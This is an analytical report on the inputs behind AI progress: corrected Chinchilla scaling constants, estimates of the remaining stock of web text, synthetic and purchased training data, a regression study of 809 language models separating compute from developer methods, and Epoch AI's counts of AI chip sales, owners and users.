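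To test their conclusions, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training used about as much compute as it had for Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with four times the parameters and about a fifth of the training text. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test. This led developers to adopt a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter.

But the published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered much of the data from a chart in the original paper and refitted the formula. The original team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. The last two rows below show each version's prediction for a model of Chinchilla's size and training.

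| | Original fit (2022) | Corrected fit (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.3658 |
| Fall in loss from doubling the tokens | 0.029 | 0.017 |
| Fall in loss from doubling the parameters | 0.018 | 0.017 |

If a developer has divided compute well between parameters and text, doubling either one should help about equally. The corrected fit predicts this at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens of text per parameter. The original fit implied that Chinchilla should have been trained on much more text.

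With the corrected constants, doubling Chinchilla's tokens from 1.4 to 2.8 trillion works out as follows:

- Before: 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974
- After: 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0584 = 1.957

Only the last term changes. The average (geometric mean) probability the model gives to the correct next token rises from 13.9 to 14.1 percent, and the cost of training doubles. A second doubling would reduce the loss by only 0.013, and a model of this size could not reach a loss below 1.899 with any amount of text.

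Small differences in loss like these can go with large differences in ability. The same formula puts Gopher's loss at 2.000, 0.026 above Chinchilla's, yet Chinchilla scored more than 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

The formula is now mostly of historical interest. It covers only pretraining and assumes fresh text of constant quality, whereas developers filter and repeat their text. It also minimizes the cost of training, but a company with millions of users cares more about the cost of inference, so it will train a smaller model on far more text than the 20-to-1 rule suggests. Qwen3-1.7B was trained on about 21,000 tokens per parameter.

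### How much text is left

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues, also at Epoch AI, made the best-known estimate of the supply in *Will we run out of data?* (2024). They put the text on the indexed web, meaning pages that search engines can find, at about 510 trillion tokens. They assumed that 10 to 40 percent of it was good enough to train on, and that training on it several times would be worth three to five times as much as using it once. This gave an effective stock of roughly 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If datasets kept growing at their past rate, developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. They would run out sooner if they trained small models on unusually large amounts of text, as many now do.

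More recent figures give a slightly earlier date. Alibaba released Qwen3, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens, in April 2025. If the largest datasets have grown 2.5-fold a year since then, the rate that Bengio and colleagues report, they will reach 300 trillion tokens in the second half of 2027. They would have passed the bottom of the range in mid-2026 and would reach the top at the end of 2028. But Qwen3's total included text written by other models. The leading American companies also do not publish their totals, so outsiders cannot tell whether the growth has continued.

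Printed books would not delay the date by much. Google counted about 130 million distinct books in 2010. At 120,000 tokens each, they come to about 16 trillion tokens, less than half of Qwen3's training data. Private messages and company documents would add far more, but developers generally can't access them.

Economists disagree about whether running out of text would stop progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite three works that treat a lack of good data as a possible bottleneck, but also a 2024 study which found that most improvements in algorithms let a model learn more from the same text. If that continues, a fixed stock of text becomes more useful every year. The Chinchilla formula also suggests that the penalty for too little text is already small at a few hundred trillion tokens, where a larger model or better post-training would probably help more than additional text.

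### Repeating text and generating it

The cheapest reply to a shortage is to use the same text again. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues ran about 400 training runs for *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), on models of up to 9 billion parameters, and fitted a formula for the value of repetition. With U unique tokens and R repeats after the first pass:

- Effective tokens = U + U × 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R ÷ 15.4))

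Training on the same text four times is as useful as training once on 3.7 times as much unique text. Sixteen passes are equivalent to only 10.6 times as much, and more passes can't raise this above 16.4 times. Larger models memorise text more easily, so the limits may be lower for frontier models.

Developers can also have models write new training text. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained each generation of a model on the previous generation's output, and the text degraded into nonsense. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues soon found that this did not happen if the original human text stayed in the training data, as it does in practice. Training on rewritten text can even work better than repeating the original. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI tested this for its model Kimi K2 in 2025, a model trained ten times on the same factual text answered 23.8 percent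 of a set of factual questions correctly, while one trained once on each of ten rewrites answered 28.9 percent correctly.

However, rewriting a text adds no new facts. Synthetic text adds the most in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and discard the wrong ones, and in distillation, where a stronger model writes the examples.

### Paying for data

The web has little suitable text for much of what companies now want models to do, such as drafting a contract or reconciling accounts, because people rarely publish the steps they took or the mistakes they corrected. Developers therefore pay professionals to write problems, sample answers and marking schemes. Their suppliers include Surge AI, which Reuters reported had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024, and Scale AI, in which Meta has since bought a large stake. A third supplier, Mercor, said in October 2025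 that it was paying its experts more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of over $85 an hour. That comes to almost $550 million a year.

Developers also buy environments for reinforcement learning. An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of an online shop or a folder of unfinished code, with tasks to do there and a program that scores the results. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. People in the business told Epoch AI, in interviews published in January 2026, that a task typically cost $200 to $2,000. At those prices, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks, compared with about 105,000 problems in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning.

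These sums come from plans and sellers' figures, not audited accounts. If they are roughly right, a leading developer may spend as much on made-to-order data in a year or two as Anthropic will pay in the settlement, and far more than Anthropic spent on printed books. Easing the shortage of text would then depend partly on money and partly on finding skilled people, because a task that would challenge a frontier model needs an author who can solve it.

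### Does a large population help?

In *AI Superpowers* (2018), Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who had run Google's business in China, argued that data would give China an advantage in AI, and called the country the Saudi Arabia of data. China had more internet users than any other country, and they used their phones to pay for meals, rent bicycles and see doctors, so its companies recorded much more of daily life. Lee thought that the main breakthroughs in AI had already happened and now had to be applied. He expected a competent engineer with a lot of data to do this better than a brilliant one with less.

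In a 2020 *Foreign Affairs* article, whose opening CSET reproduces, Ben Buchanan treated the comparison of data with oil as a cliché. He accepted that China did well on data and algorithms, but argued that policymakers were neglecting computing power, which he said was essential and could give one country leverage over another. Buchanan then joined the Biden White House and helped design its restrictions on chip exports to China. In a late 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he said that he could not have proved his argument in 2021, but that the scaling laws had held for five years and had shown he was right.

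He has an interest in that conclusion, since his policy depended on it, but he was mostly right about language models. Bicycle rental records are not much use for training a chatbot. Useful web text is open to everyone, and a large population doesn't guarantee much of it. Only about 5 percent of the pages in Common Crawl are in Chinese, compared with more than 40 percent in English. Alibaba still assembled one of the largest training sets any company has disclosed, and neither country has been short of pretraining text so far.

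Lee's argument is stronger for the products he had in mind, such as recommending videos or judging loan applications, where a company learns from its own customers. It could also become relevant again for language models, because people who use an AI system at work leave a record of real tasks and of which answers they accepted. A company's advantage from these records depends on how many users it has and whether it may train on their data, and the population of its home country is only a rough guide to either.

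Buchanan's evidence is also limited because the scaling laws do not rank computing power above data. Under the 6ND rule, a developer can only use more training compute by adding parameters or tokens, and in the Chinchilla formula, a shortage of either raises the predicted loss. Computing power was the scarcer input in 2020 partly because text was still abundant.

### Why outsiders can't count it

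Data can be harder for outsiders to track than chips, which have a maker, a price and a power supply. Anthropic downloaded seven million books, and the public did not notice for years. The company also tried to keep its book purchases quiet. Price quotes an internal planning document: "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this." Anthropic told book distributors that it was buying for a "research library".

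Even with a full catalogue of that library, an analyst could not have worked out what went into Claude. The library held five pirated copies of one of the authors' novels, many books were never used for training, and each model had its own mix. Token counts are also an uneven measure, because every developer divides text in its own way and a page that an editor has approved is more valuable than a page of spam. Spending would be a better guide for data made to order, but companies do not report it separately.

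The court had powers that no analyst has, yet it established only part of what Anthropic trained its models on. Alsup's ruling describes models that Anthropic trained on parts of both pirate libraries. In the settlement, the company certified that it had used neither library in any commercial model. Both can be true if Anthropic never sold the models in question, but an outsider cannot check. Anthropic gave the plaintiffs a spreadsheet of the data mixes for various models, then took it back in April 2025. The two sides were still arguing over it when Alsup ruled.

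## Software: what a study of 809 language models says about methods and scale

Unlike dataset size or chip speed, a company's methods have no common unit of measurement, and companies keep many of them private. Researchers therefore measure software indirectly, by comparing a model's performance with what they would expect from its training compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to find out whether leading developers owe their position to private techniques or to spending more on compute.

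### How the study divides up a score

They measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam with up to ten possible answers to each question, and adjusted the scores so that pure guessing earns zero. They calculated training compute with the 6ND rule. Then they ran a regression, which finds the values that make an equation fit the data as closely as possible:

- ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

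Here y is the adjusted score as a fraction. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which Mertens and colleagues used because a score can't rise above 100 percent. Ten times the compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds, which raises a score of 50 percent to 69 percent but a score of 90 percent to only 95 percent.

The equation splits performance into four parts:

- Scale is the part that comes from training compute.
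- Shared progress is what developers in general gained over time at the same compute. The study compares three periods, the first ending in September 2023 and the last starting in July 2024.
- The developer effect is a company's usual advantage over small developers at the same compute and in the same period. This is the "secret sauce".
- The model effect is whatever remains.

Any of the last three can be converted into the amount of compute that would have had the same effect:

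- Compute factor = 10^(effect ÷ 0.789)

The period effect for the last period is 0.692, which gives a factor of 7.5. A developer in the first period would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match a typical model of the last. For a model that would have scored 50 percent, the gain works out as follows:

- log₁₀(7.5) × 0.789 = 0.69
- New odds of a correct answer = e^0.69, or about 2 to 1
- New score = 67 percent

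### Large models and small ones

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of the best models' performance to compute. That share is hard to interpret because a logarithmic scale has no natural zero from which to measure compute's contribution. Changes between two models are easier to interpret. The best score rose from 30.2 percent in the first period, by Meta's Llama 2 70B, to 84.6 percent in the last, by OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The study also compares the first model to pass 15 percent, Google's Flan-UL2, with the smallest later model from a major developer to do so, Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which used a fiftieth of the compute. The table divides both changes into their parts, in log-odds. The columns do not add up exactly because of rounding.

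| Source of the change | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, the increase in compute alone would predict a larger improvement than the one observed, and GPT-4.5 is less efficient than expected from OpenAI's other models. Among small models, shared progress and the developer's own methods together made up for a 50-fold cut in compute.

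Across all 809 models, compute explains a much smaller part of the differences, about 32 percent. Developer effects explain 14 to 18 percent, depending on whether the sample includes small developers, and 47 percent remains unexplained. This is partly because most of the models are not separate training runs. The sample comes mainly from a public leaderboard of open-weight models, where 770 entries are adjusted versions of 211 base models. Mertens and colleagues usually gave each version the token count of its base model.

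The developer effects are large but uneven. The standard error indicates how far chance could have moved each estimate.

| Developer | Effect in log-odds | Standard error | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.28 | 0.22 | 2.3 |
| Meta | 0.54 | 0.28 | 5 |
| Google | 0.63 | 0.20 | 6 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.67 | 0.20 | 7 |
| Anthropic | 0.74 | 0.66 | 9 |
| OpenAI | 0.81 | 0.69 | 10 |
| xAI | 0.89 | 0.75 | 13 |
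| 01.AI | 1.07 | 0.16 | 23 |
| Microsoft | 1.41 | 0.09 | 60 |
| Nvidia | 1.41 | 0.07 | 61 |

For DeepSeek, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, the effect could be zero. OpenAI's standard error is so large that its true factor could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to about 550. The study is good evidence that developers differ, but it can't rank the companies people most want to compare.

Models from the same company also differ widely in how efficiently they use compute. Among the ten main developers, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile, after adjusting for company and date. Some of these models were probably experiments, and others were made for tasks that MMLU-Pro does not test.

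### What the developer effect contains

Mertens and colleagues list good datasets, teacher models and skilled engineering among the possible causes of the developer effect, and do not equate it with algorithms. The regression cannot separate these causes.

The results for the two companies at the top of the table suggest that teacher models matter a lot. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and training what remained on the larger model's outputs. Microsoft's best-known small models, the Phi series, relied heavily on text that larger models had written. The 6ND rule counts only the compute used to train the small model, so the benefit of the teacher's compute shows up in the regression as better technique at Nvidia or Microsoft. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho gives an early example of how large the saving in compute can be. DistilBERT,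 a distilled version of Google's language model BERT, kept 97 percent of the original's capabilities for 3 percent of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself.

### How firm the frontier result is

The compute figures are least reliable for the most important models. OpenAI and its closest rivals do not publish parameter or token counts, so for 16 models Mertens and colleagues used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.AI, which they acknowledge are very uncertain. Their figure for GPT-4.5 is 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times the figure for Grok 4, the largest run that Epoch AI lists. It is also about seven times what 100,000 H100s could do in 165 days at 40 percent of their peak rate, the highest numbers that Josh You considered for GPT-4.5 in his estimate of OpenAI's spending. If the true figure were 5 × 10²⁶, compute would account for 2.2 of the 2.5 points in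 log-odds, and about half of GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency would disappear.

The study also assumes that a tenfold increase in compute has the same effect at every size. When Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' models into halves by compute, a tenfold increase added 1.10 to the log-odds in the lower half and 0.47 in the upper. At the lower rate, compute would explain 1.7 of the 2.5 points. But overestimates like the one for GPT-4.5 would make that rate look too low, so compute's share of the improvement is probably between the results of these two corrections, at two thirds to nine tenths.

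To check that the estimates had not driven the result, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect models. The best model of the last period was then DeepSeek-V3, at 73.2 percent, and compute still looked like the main cause. But they put V3's compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, which is what the 6ND rule gives for all 671 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. V3 is a mixture of experts that uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so the rule should give about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 18 times less. The published breakdown for this check is also wrong. Its parts add up to 1.2 and its total is given as 2.5, but a rise from 30.2 to 73.2 percent is 1.8 in log-odds.

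With the lower compute figure and the rest of the regression unchanged, scale explains about a quarter of the improvement from Llama 2 to DeepSeek-V3. The same mistake probably explains at least part of DeepSeek's last place in the table of developers. GPT-4.5 reached the top mainly through compute, while V3 came within about 11 points of it mainly through better methods and data, so the conclusion depends heavily on which model represents the frontier.

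The estimate of shared progress is also fragile. The period effects for the second and third periods are almost equal, at 0.70 and 0.69, so the whole 7.5-fold gain appears between the first period and the second. The same calculation gives a 51-fold gain for the major developers' larger models and a 1.7-fold gain for their smaller ones, though the smaller models may not have gained at all.

Mertens and colleagues could do little about the study's other main limits. They left out ten reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, because nobody outside the companies knew how much compute these models used while answering. With them included, progress at the frontier depended somewhat less on scale. Most leading models released since March 2025 reason before answering and have had much more reinforcement learning, which the 6ND rule largely misses. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises an August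 2025 analysis which found that, on some tests, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer had been. Mertens and colleagues also repeated their work on a second test, of hard mathematics problems. Compute still explained about three quarters of the best models' performance, while shared progress rose to 11-fold and the spread between models to 186-fold.

The study is good evidence that compute was the largest single cause of progress at the frontier up to early 2025, and that methods and data mattered more below the frontier. The figure of 80 to 90 percent is much less certain, and it shouldn't be applied to models from late 2026.

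### Estimates of the yearly gain

If the 7.5-fold gain is spread over the 19 or 20 months between the middle of the first period and the middle of the last, it comes to about 3.5-fold a year. Earlier work had reached a similar rate with different data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, mostly from published papers, and measured how well each predicted the text of Wikipedia or of a standard collection of news articles. They took the Chinchilla formula and replaced the real numbers of parameters and tokens with effective ones that grow as methods improve:

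- Effective parameters = N × e^(a × years)
- Effective tokens = D × e^(b × years)

Because compute is proportional to N times D, its efficiency grows at the combined rate a + b. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. This is a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency per year, for pretraining only. Even so, they concluded that growth in compute had contributed more to performance than better methods had.

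Their formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, but the developer effects in the later study contradict that assumption. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that the assumption could have badly distorted the result, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate. Anson Ho, the paper's lead author, has since called Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

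Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the innovations behind the total gain of about 22,000-fold that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They trained small transformers, removed one modern improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. The improvements and the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time, together made training 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, which overstates the total because the improvements overlap.

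The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, and the gap between the two grew with scale. At an easy target for loss the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient, and at a harder one 29 times. Extending the trend to a typical notable model of 2023, at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, they arrived at this breakdown:

- 352 (transformer instead of LSTM) × 3.7 (Chinchilla's balance of parameters and text) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

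On this account, two innovations produced most of the decade's gain, and the gain grew because developers kept using more compute. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, and a small error in the trend would change the total a great deal. It is more certain that the same published method can produce a much larger gain for a developer with a large cluster. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the decade's gain at only about 20-fold for a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the gain from better chips.

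This also means there is no single rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose a developer trains ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers without changing the design. The developer's efficiency appears to grow 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, simply because the runs are getting bigger, but stays at a constant factor of two relative to ordinary transformers. Forecasts usually ignore this difference. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI could affect the economy, multiplies compute by the same efficiency figure at every scale, a simplification acknowledged in its documentation.

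Cunningham and colleagues illustrate what could follow with an extreme case, in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

- Capability = T × (A or T, whichever is smaller)

Once A exceeds T, further discoveries add nothing until the developer buys more compute. But researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because runs were getting larger. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have looked for methods that suit small ones. Small runs have certainly become more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had fallen 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

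Estimates for the whole training process, including post-training, are higher and vary more. Cunningham and colleagues cite one of 3.5-fold a year. Ho's best guess in February 2026 was 10-fold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure was between 2-fold and 50-fold. He thinks better data accounts for much of the gain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so 10-fold a year implies a million-fold improvement between them, and he doubts that their designs differ enough to explain it. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year, but prices also reflect cheaper chips and competition.

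These estimates are less independent than they look. Neil Thompson of MIT is an author of the 2024 paper, the LSTM experiments and the study of 809 models, and Ho led the 2024 paper before making his own estimate in 2026. A gain of several-fold a year is well supported, but there is little evidence for a forecast that depends on whether the gain is threefold or tenfold.

### What researchers said about halving each input

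In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They asked some respondents to estimate how much less progress there would have been over the past decade if only half as much of one input had been available. The inputs were researchers' effort, cheaper computing, work on training data, funding, and progress in algorithms.

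The respondents thought that a smaller fall in computing costs would have done the most damage, and that halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms would have done the least. They thought all five inputs had mattered substantially, and the differences between inputs were modest compared with the respondents' disagreement about each one.

The comparison was not quite fair, however, because the question cut computing much more severely than researchers' effort, which it only halved. For computing, it halved the fall in cost on a logarithmic scale. If costs had fallen 100-fold, respondents had to imagine a 10-fold fall, which would leave computing ten times as expensive at the end of the decade. The inputs also affect one another, since fewer researchers would presumably have found fewer algorithms. Grace and colleagues suspect that some people misunderstood the question, because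 surprisingly many put the loss at 0 or 100 percent. The survey therefore shows that researchers considered every input important, but it is weak evidence for how they rank.

### How methods spread

Methods often spread through published papers. Google's researchers described the transformer in 2017 and DeepMind published the Chinchilla results in 2022, and competitors used both. Open code also spreads the engineering, so a team can install FlashAttention without being able to write it. Code written for one company's chips, such as Nvidia's CUDA software, is harder to move to other chips.

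Unpublished methods also spread, partly because researchers change employers. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Ben Mann all worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI, then helped found Anthropic and brought their knowledge of what works at scale. Such knowledge includes failures, which companies seldom publish. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Someone who has seen an idea fail in a large run can save the next employer from paying to repeat it. Competitors can also learn from a finished product, by distilling its outputs or just by knowing that something is possible. OpenAI did not publish how it trained o1, yet DeepSeek came close to matching it within months.

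The measure of shared progress in the study of 809 models shows that developers improved at the same time. They might have done so by copying one another, making the same discoveries separately or using the same teacher models, and the study can't show how much each contributed. Mertens and colleagues do infer from the developer effects that methods spread more slowly than people often assume.

### Can software be counted as a holding?

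Analysts face a different problem in crediting each kind of software to a company or country. A published method is available to everyone, so crediting it to the country where its inventors worked does little to show who can use it.

A private method gives its owner a temporary advantage. If the compute needed for a given performance falls threefold a year, rivals who keep up with that trend will close a twofold lead in efficiency in less than eight months and a tenfold lead in about two years. They could catch up sooner if AI systems take over more of the search for better methods. Even if an outsider could get a list of a company's private techniques, it would soon be out of date.

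The usual measurements don't solve this, because they start from the finished models. Cunningham and colleagues compare algorithmic progress to productivity, which economists estimate as the growth in output that growth in labour and capital does not explain. To score a developer's software this way, an analyst has to test its models first, and those tests already show what the models can do.

The 41-fold spread within companies suggests that a developer's efficiency isn't consistent enough for the score to help predict its next model. If the regression predicted a score of 50 percent for a new model from a known developer, and that spread was roughly even in both directions, the actual score would fall between about 35 and 65 percent in eight cases out of ten.

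## Hardware: Epoch AI's count of who owns and who uses AI chips

Chips are easier to count than methods because chipmakers report revenue to investors and publish each chip's speed. In 2026 Epoch AI released three sets of estimates, covering the AI chips sold worldwide, the companies that own them and the developers that use them. Owners and users are often different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent almost all the chips they use.

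### Why ordinary processors are not enough

The processor in a laptop has a few powerful cores that handle varied instructions quickly. A neural network mostly needs the same multiplications and additions done independently on billions of numbers, so AI chips have thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, twice its rate on the 16-bit numbers that the Olmo 3 team used.

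These units sit idle unless memory supplies numbers fast enough, so chip makers put stacks of high-bandwidth memory next to the processor, in the same package. Memory matters most when a model is writing. As the technical blogger jianyuh (2026), in *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)*, explains, a model reads all the tokens of a request together, and arithmetic limits the speed. It then writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory again. Suppose a single H100, whose memory delivers 3.35 trillion bytes per second, runs a model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each. For every token it writes:

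- Fetching the parameters takes 70 billion ÷ 3.35 trillion = 21 milliseconds
- The arithmetic takes 2 × 70 billion ÷ 1,979 trillion = 0.07 milliseconds

The chip spends about 300 times as long fetching data as calculating. Operators reduce this waste by answering many users at once, because reading the parameters once can serve them all, but each additional user takes up memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic units as the H100 but larger and faster memory. In *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, the investment firm Wing puts the H200's output on a 70-billion-parameter model at up to 1.9 times the H100's.

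Large models also need fast links between chips. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 1,053 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, more than the 640 gigabytes that a server with eight H100s holds. When engineers split each layer of a model across several chips, the chips have to exchange results at every layer, and slow links would leave them idle. Nvidia now sells most of its leading chips in racks that connect 72 of them with fast links.

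### The firms that supply them

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide more than 60 percent of the world's AI computing power. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips provide most of the rest. Google designs the overall structure of the TPU. Broadcom, an American chip company, turns this into a detailed design and orders the chips from TSMC in Taiwan.

TSMC also makes the processors for Nvidia and Amazon, and joins them to their memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. No matter how much money buyers have, they can't get more chips in a year than these firms can produce.

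### Converting chips to a common unit

A count of chips means little when some are many times faster than others. Epoch AI converts them all to H100-equivalents:

- H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second of each ÷ 1,979 trillion

Google's TPUv7 can perform about 4,600 trillion operations per second. Dividing by 1,979 trillion gives 2.3, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100s. The same calculation gives these values for other chips:

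| Chip | Designer | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | Nvidia | 0.15 |
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.66 |
| H100 | Nvidia | 1 |
| H200 | Nvidia | 1 |
| TPUv7 | Google | 2.3 |
| GB200 | Nvidia | 2.5 |

The H200 counts the same as the H100, although it can serve many more users. The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules, counts as a small fraction of an H100. But its memory is faster than the H100's, so the unit badly understates its value for inference. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training.

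In November 2026 the group introduced an Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, by this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit compute. Anyone using H100-equivalents to estimate how many people a company can serve would therefore have missed much of the recent growth.

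H100-equivalents also measure peak computing speed, which no company sustains. Olmo 3's chips ran at about 30 percent of their peak in pretraining and less in reinforcement learning. A developer that reached 40 percent would do a third more computation with the same number of H100-equivalents.

### Estimating how many chips companies have sold

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing every quarter but not how many chips it sold. Epoch AI subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services, divides the rest among types of chip using executives' remarks to investors, and divides each amount by an estimated price. In the quarter that ended in January 2025, for instance, Nvidia earned $11 billion from Blackwell, its newest generation of chips at the time, which includes the GB200. Epoch AI's price range for a GB200 is $33,000 to $42,000, which gives:

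- Chips sold = $11 billion ÷ $42,000 to $33,000 = 262,000 to 333,000
- H100-equivalents = chips sold × 2.53 = 663,000 to 843,000

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later gave shipment figures that serve as a check on the model. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the previous generation, Hopper, and 3 million Blackwells, excluding sales to China. The model estimated 4.3 million Hoppers, 8 percent too many, and 2.54 million Blackwells, 15 percent too few. It probably used slightly too high a price for Blackwell and assigned some revenue to the wrong generation.

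Estimates for the other designers are less reliable. For TPUs, Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's statements about its AI revenue, and the price of a chip from its production cost and Broadcom's likely profit margin. In January 2026 it raised its estimate of total TPU computing power by 36 percent, mostly because it now assumed that Google had switched to newer chips sooner. Its estimate of the number of chips rose by only 5 percent. In March, after Amazon disclosed its own figure, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. For Huawei's chips, it relies on outside analysts.

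By the end of 2025, companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Not all of these were running. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers a chip to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and the finished server then has to reach a data centre and be installed. If this takes three months, about 16 million were running at the end of the year, and if it takes six months, about 12 million were. The delay makes a large difference because much of the stock is new. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* attributes about 40 percent of it to the GB200 and its successor, the GB300, and Nvidia sold hardly any of either before 2025.

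Sales have kept growing since then, but growth has slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. That is twice the computing power it shipped in the second quarter and more than half the TPU capacity Google owned at the end of 2025.

### Who owns the chips

Most of the world's AI computing power belongs to five American hyperscalers, companies with very large data centres: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that they held a 71 percent share in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of those came from TPUs, with a likely range of 3.1 to 4.5 million.

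Two companies' ranges can overlap even when there is little doubt about which company has more, because the same error can affect both estimates. For example, if Epoch AI has overestimated how many chips Nvidia sold, its figures for Microsoft and Meta are both too high, since both companies buy mostly from Nvidia.

All the hyperscalers except Meta rent out computing power, and Google says about half of its machine learning capacity goes to its cloud business. Google and Meta also use many chips to choose the posts, videos and advertisements that people see. Google's quarter of the world's chips therefore doesn't show how many its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has for building and running its Gemini language models.

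### From gigawatts to chips: what developers use

OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its total capacity over several years, and it did so in units of electrical power. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) sets out how to convert these figures. An H100 and its share of a server draw 1,275 watts, and networking and other equipment add about 14 percent, for a total of 1,453. A GB200 needs about 2,090 watts. If OpenAI had used only one kind of chip at the end of 2025, the result would be:

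- H100s only: 1.9 billion watts ÷ 1,453 = 1.31 million H100-equivalents
- GB200s only: 1.9 billion watts ÷ 2,090 × 2.53 = 2.30 million H100-equivalents

The true figure depends on the mix of chips. OpenAI rents mainly Nvidia chips on long contracts, so the researchers assume that the chips it added each year had the same mix as Nvidia's sales a few months earlier. This gives 103,000 H100-equivalents for 2023, 386,000 for 2024 and 1.74 million for 2025. From 2023 to 2025, electrical power rose 9.5-fold but computing power rose 17-fold, because newer chips do more calculation per watt.

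The largest uncertainty is whether OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling and other power that never reaches the computers. Epoch AI puts the chance of this at 10 percent, in which case the 2025 total would be only a little over 1 million H100-equivalents. A separate estimate, which divides OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion by plausible rental prices, gives 1.64 million, close to the estimate from power. The two methods differ more for 2024, giving 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power.

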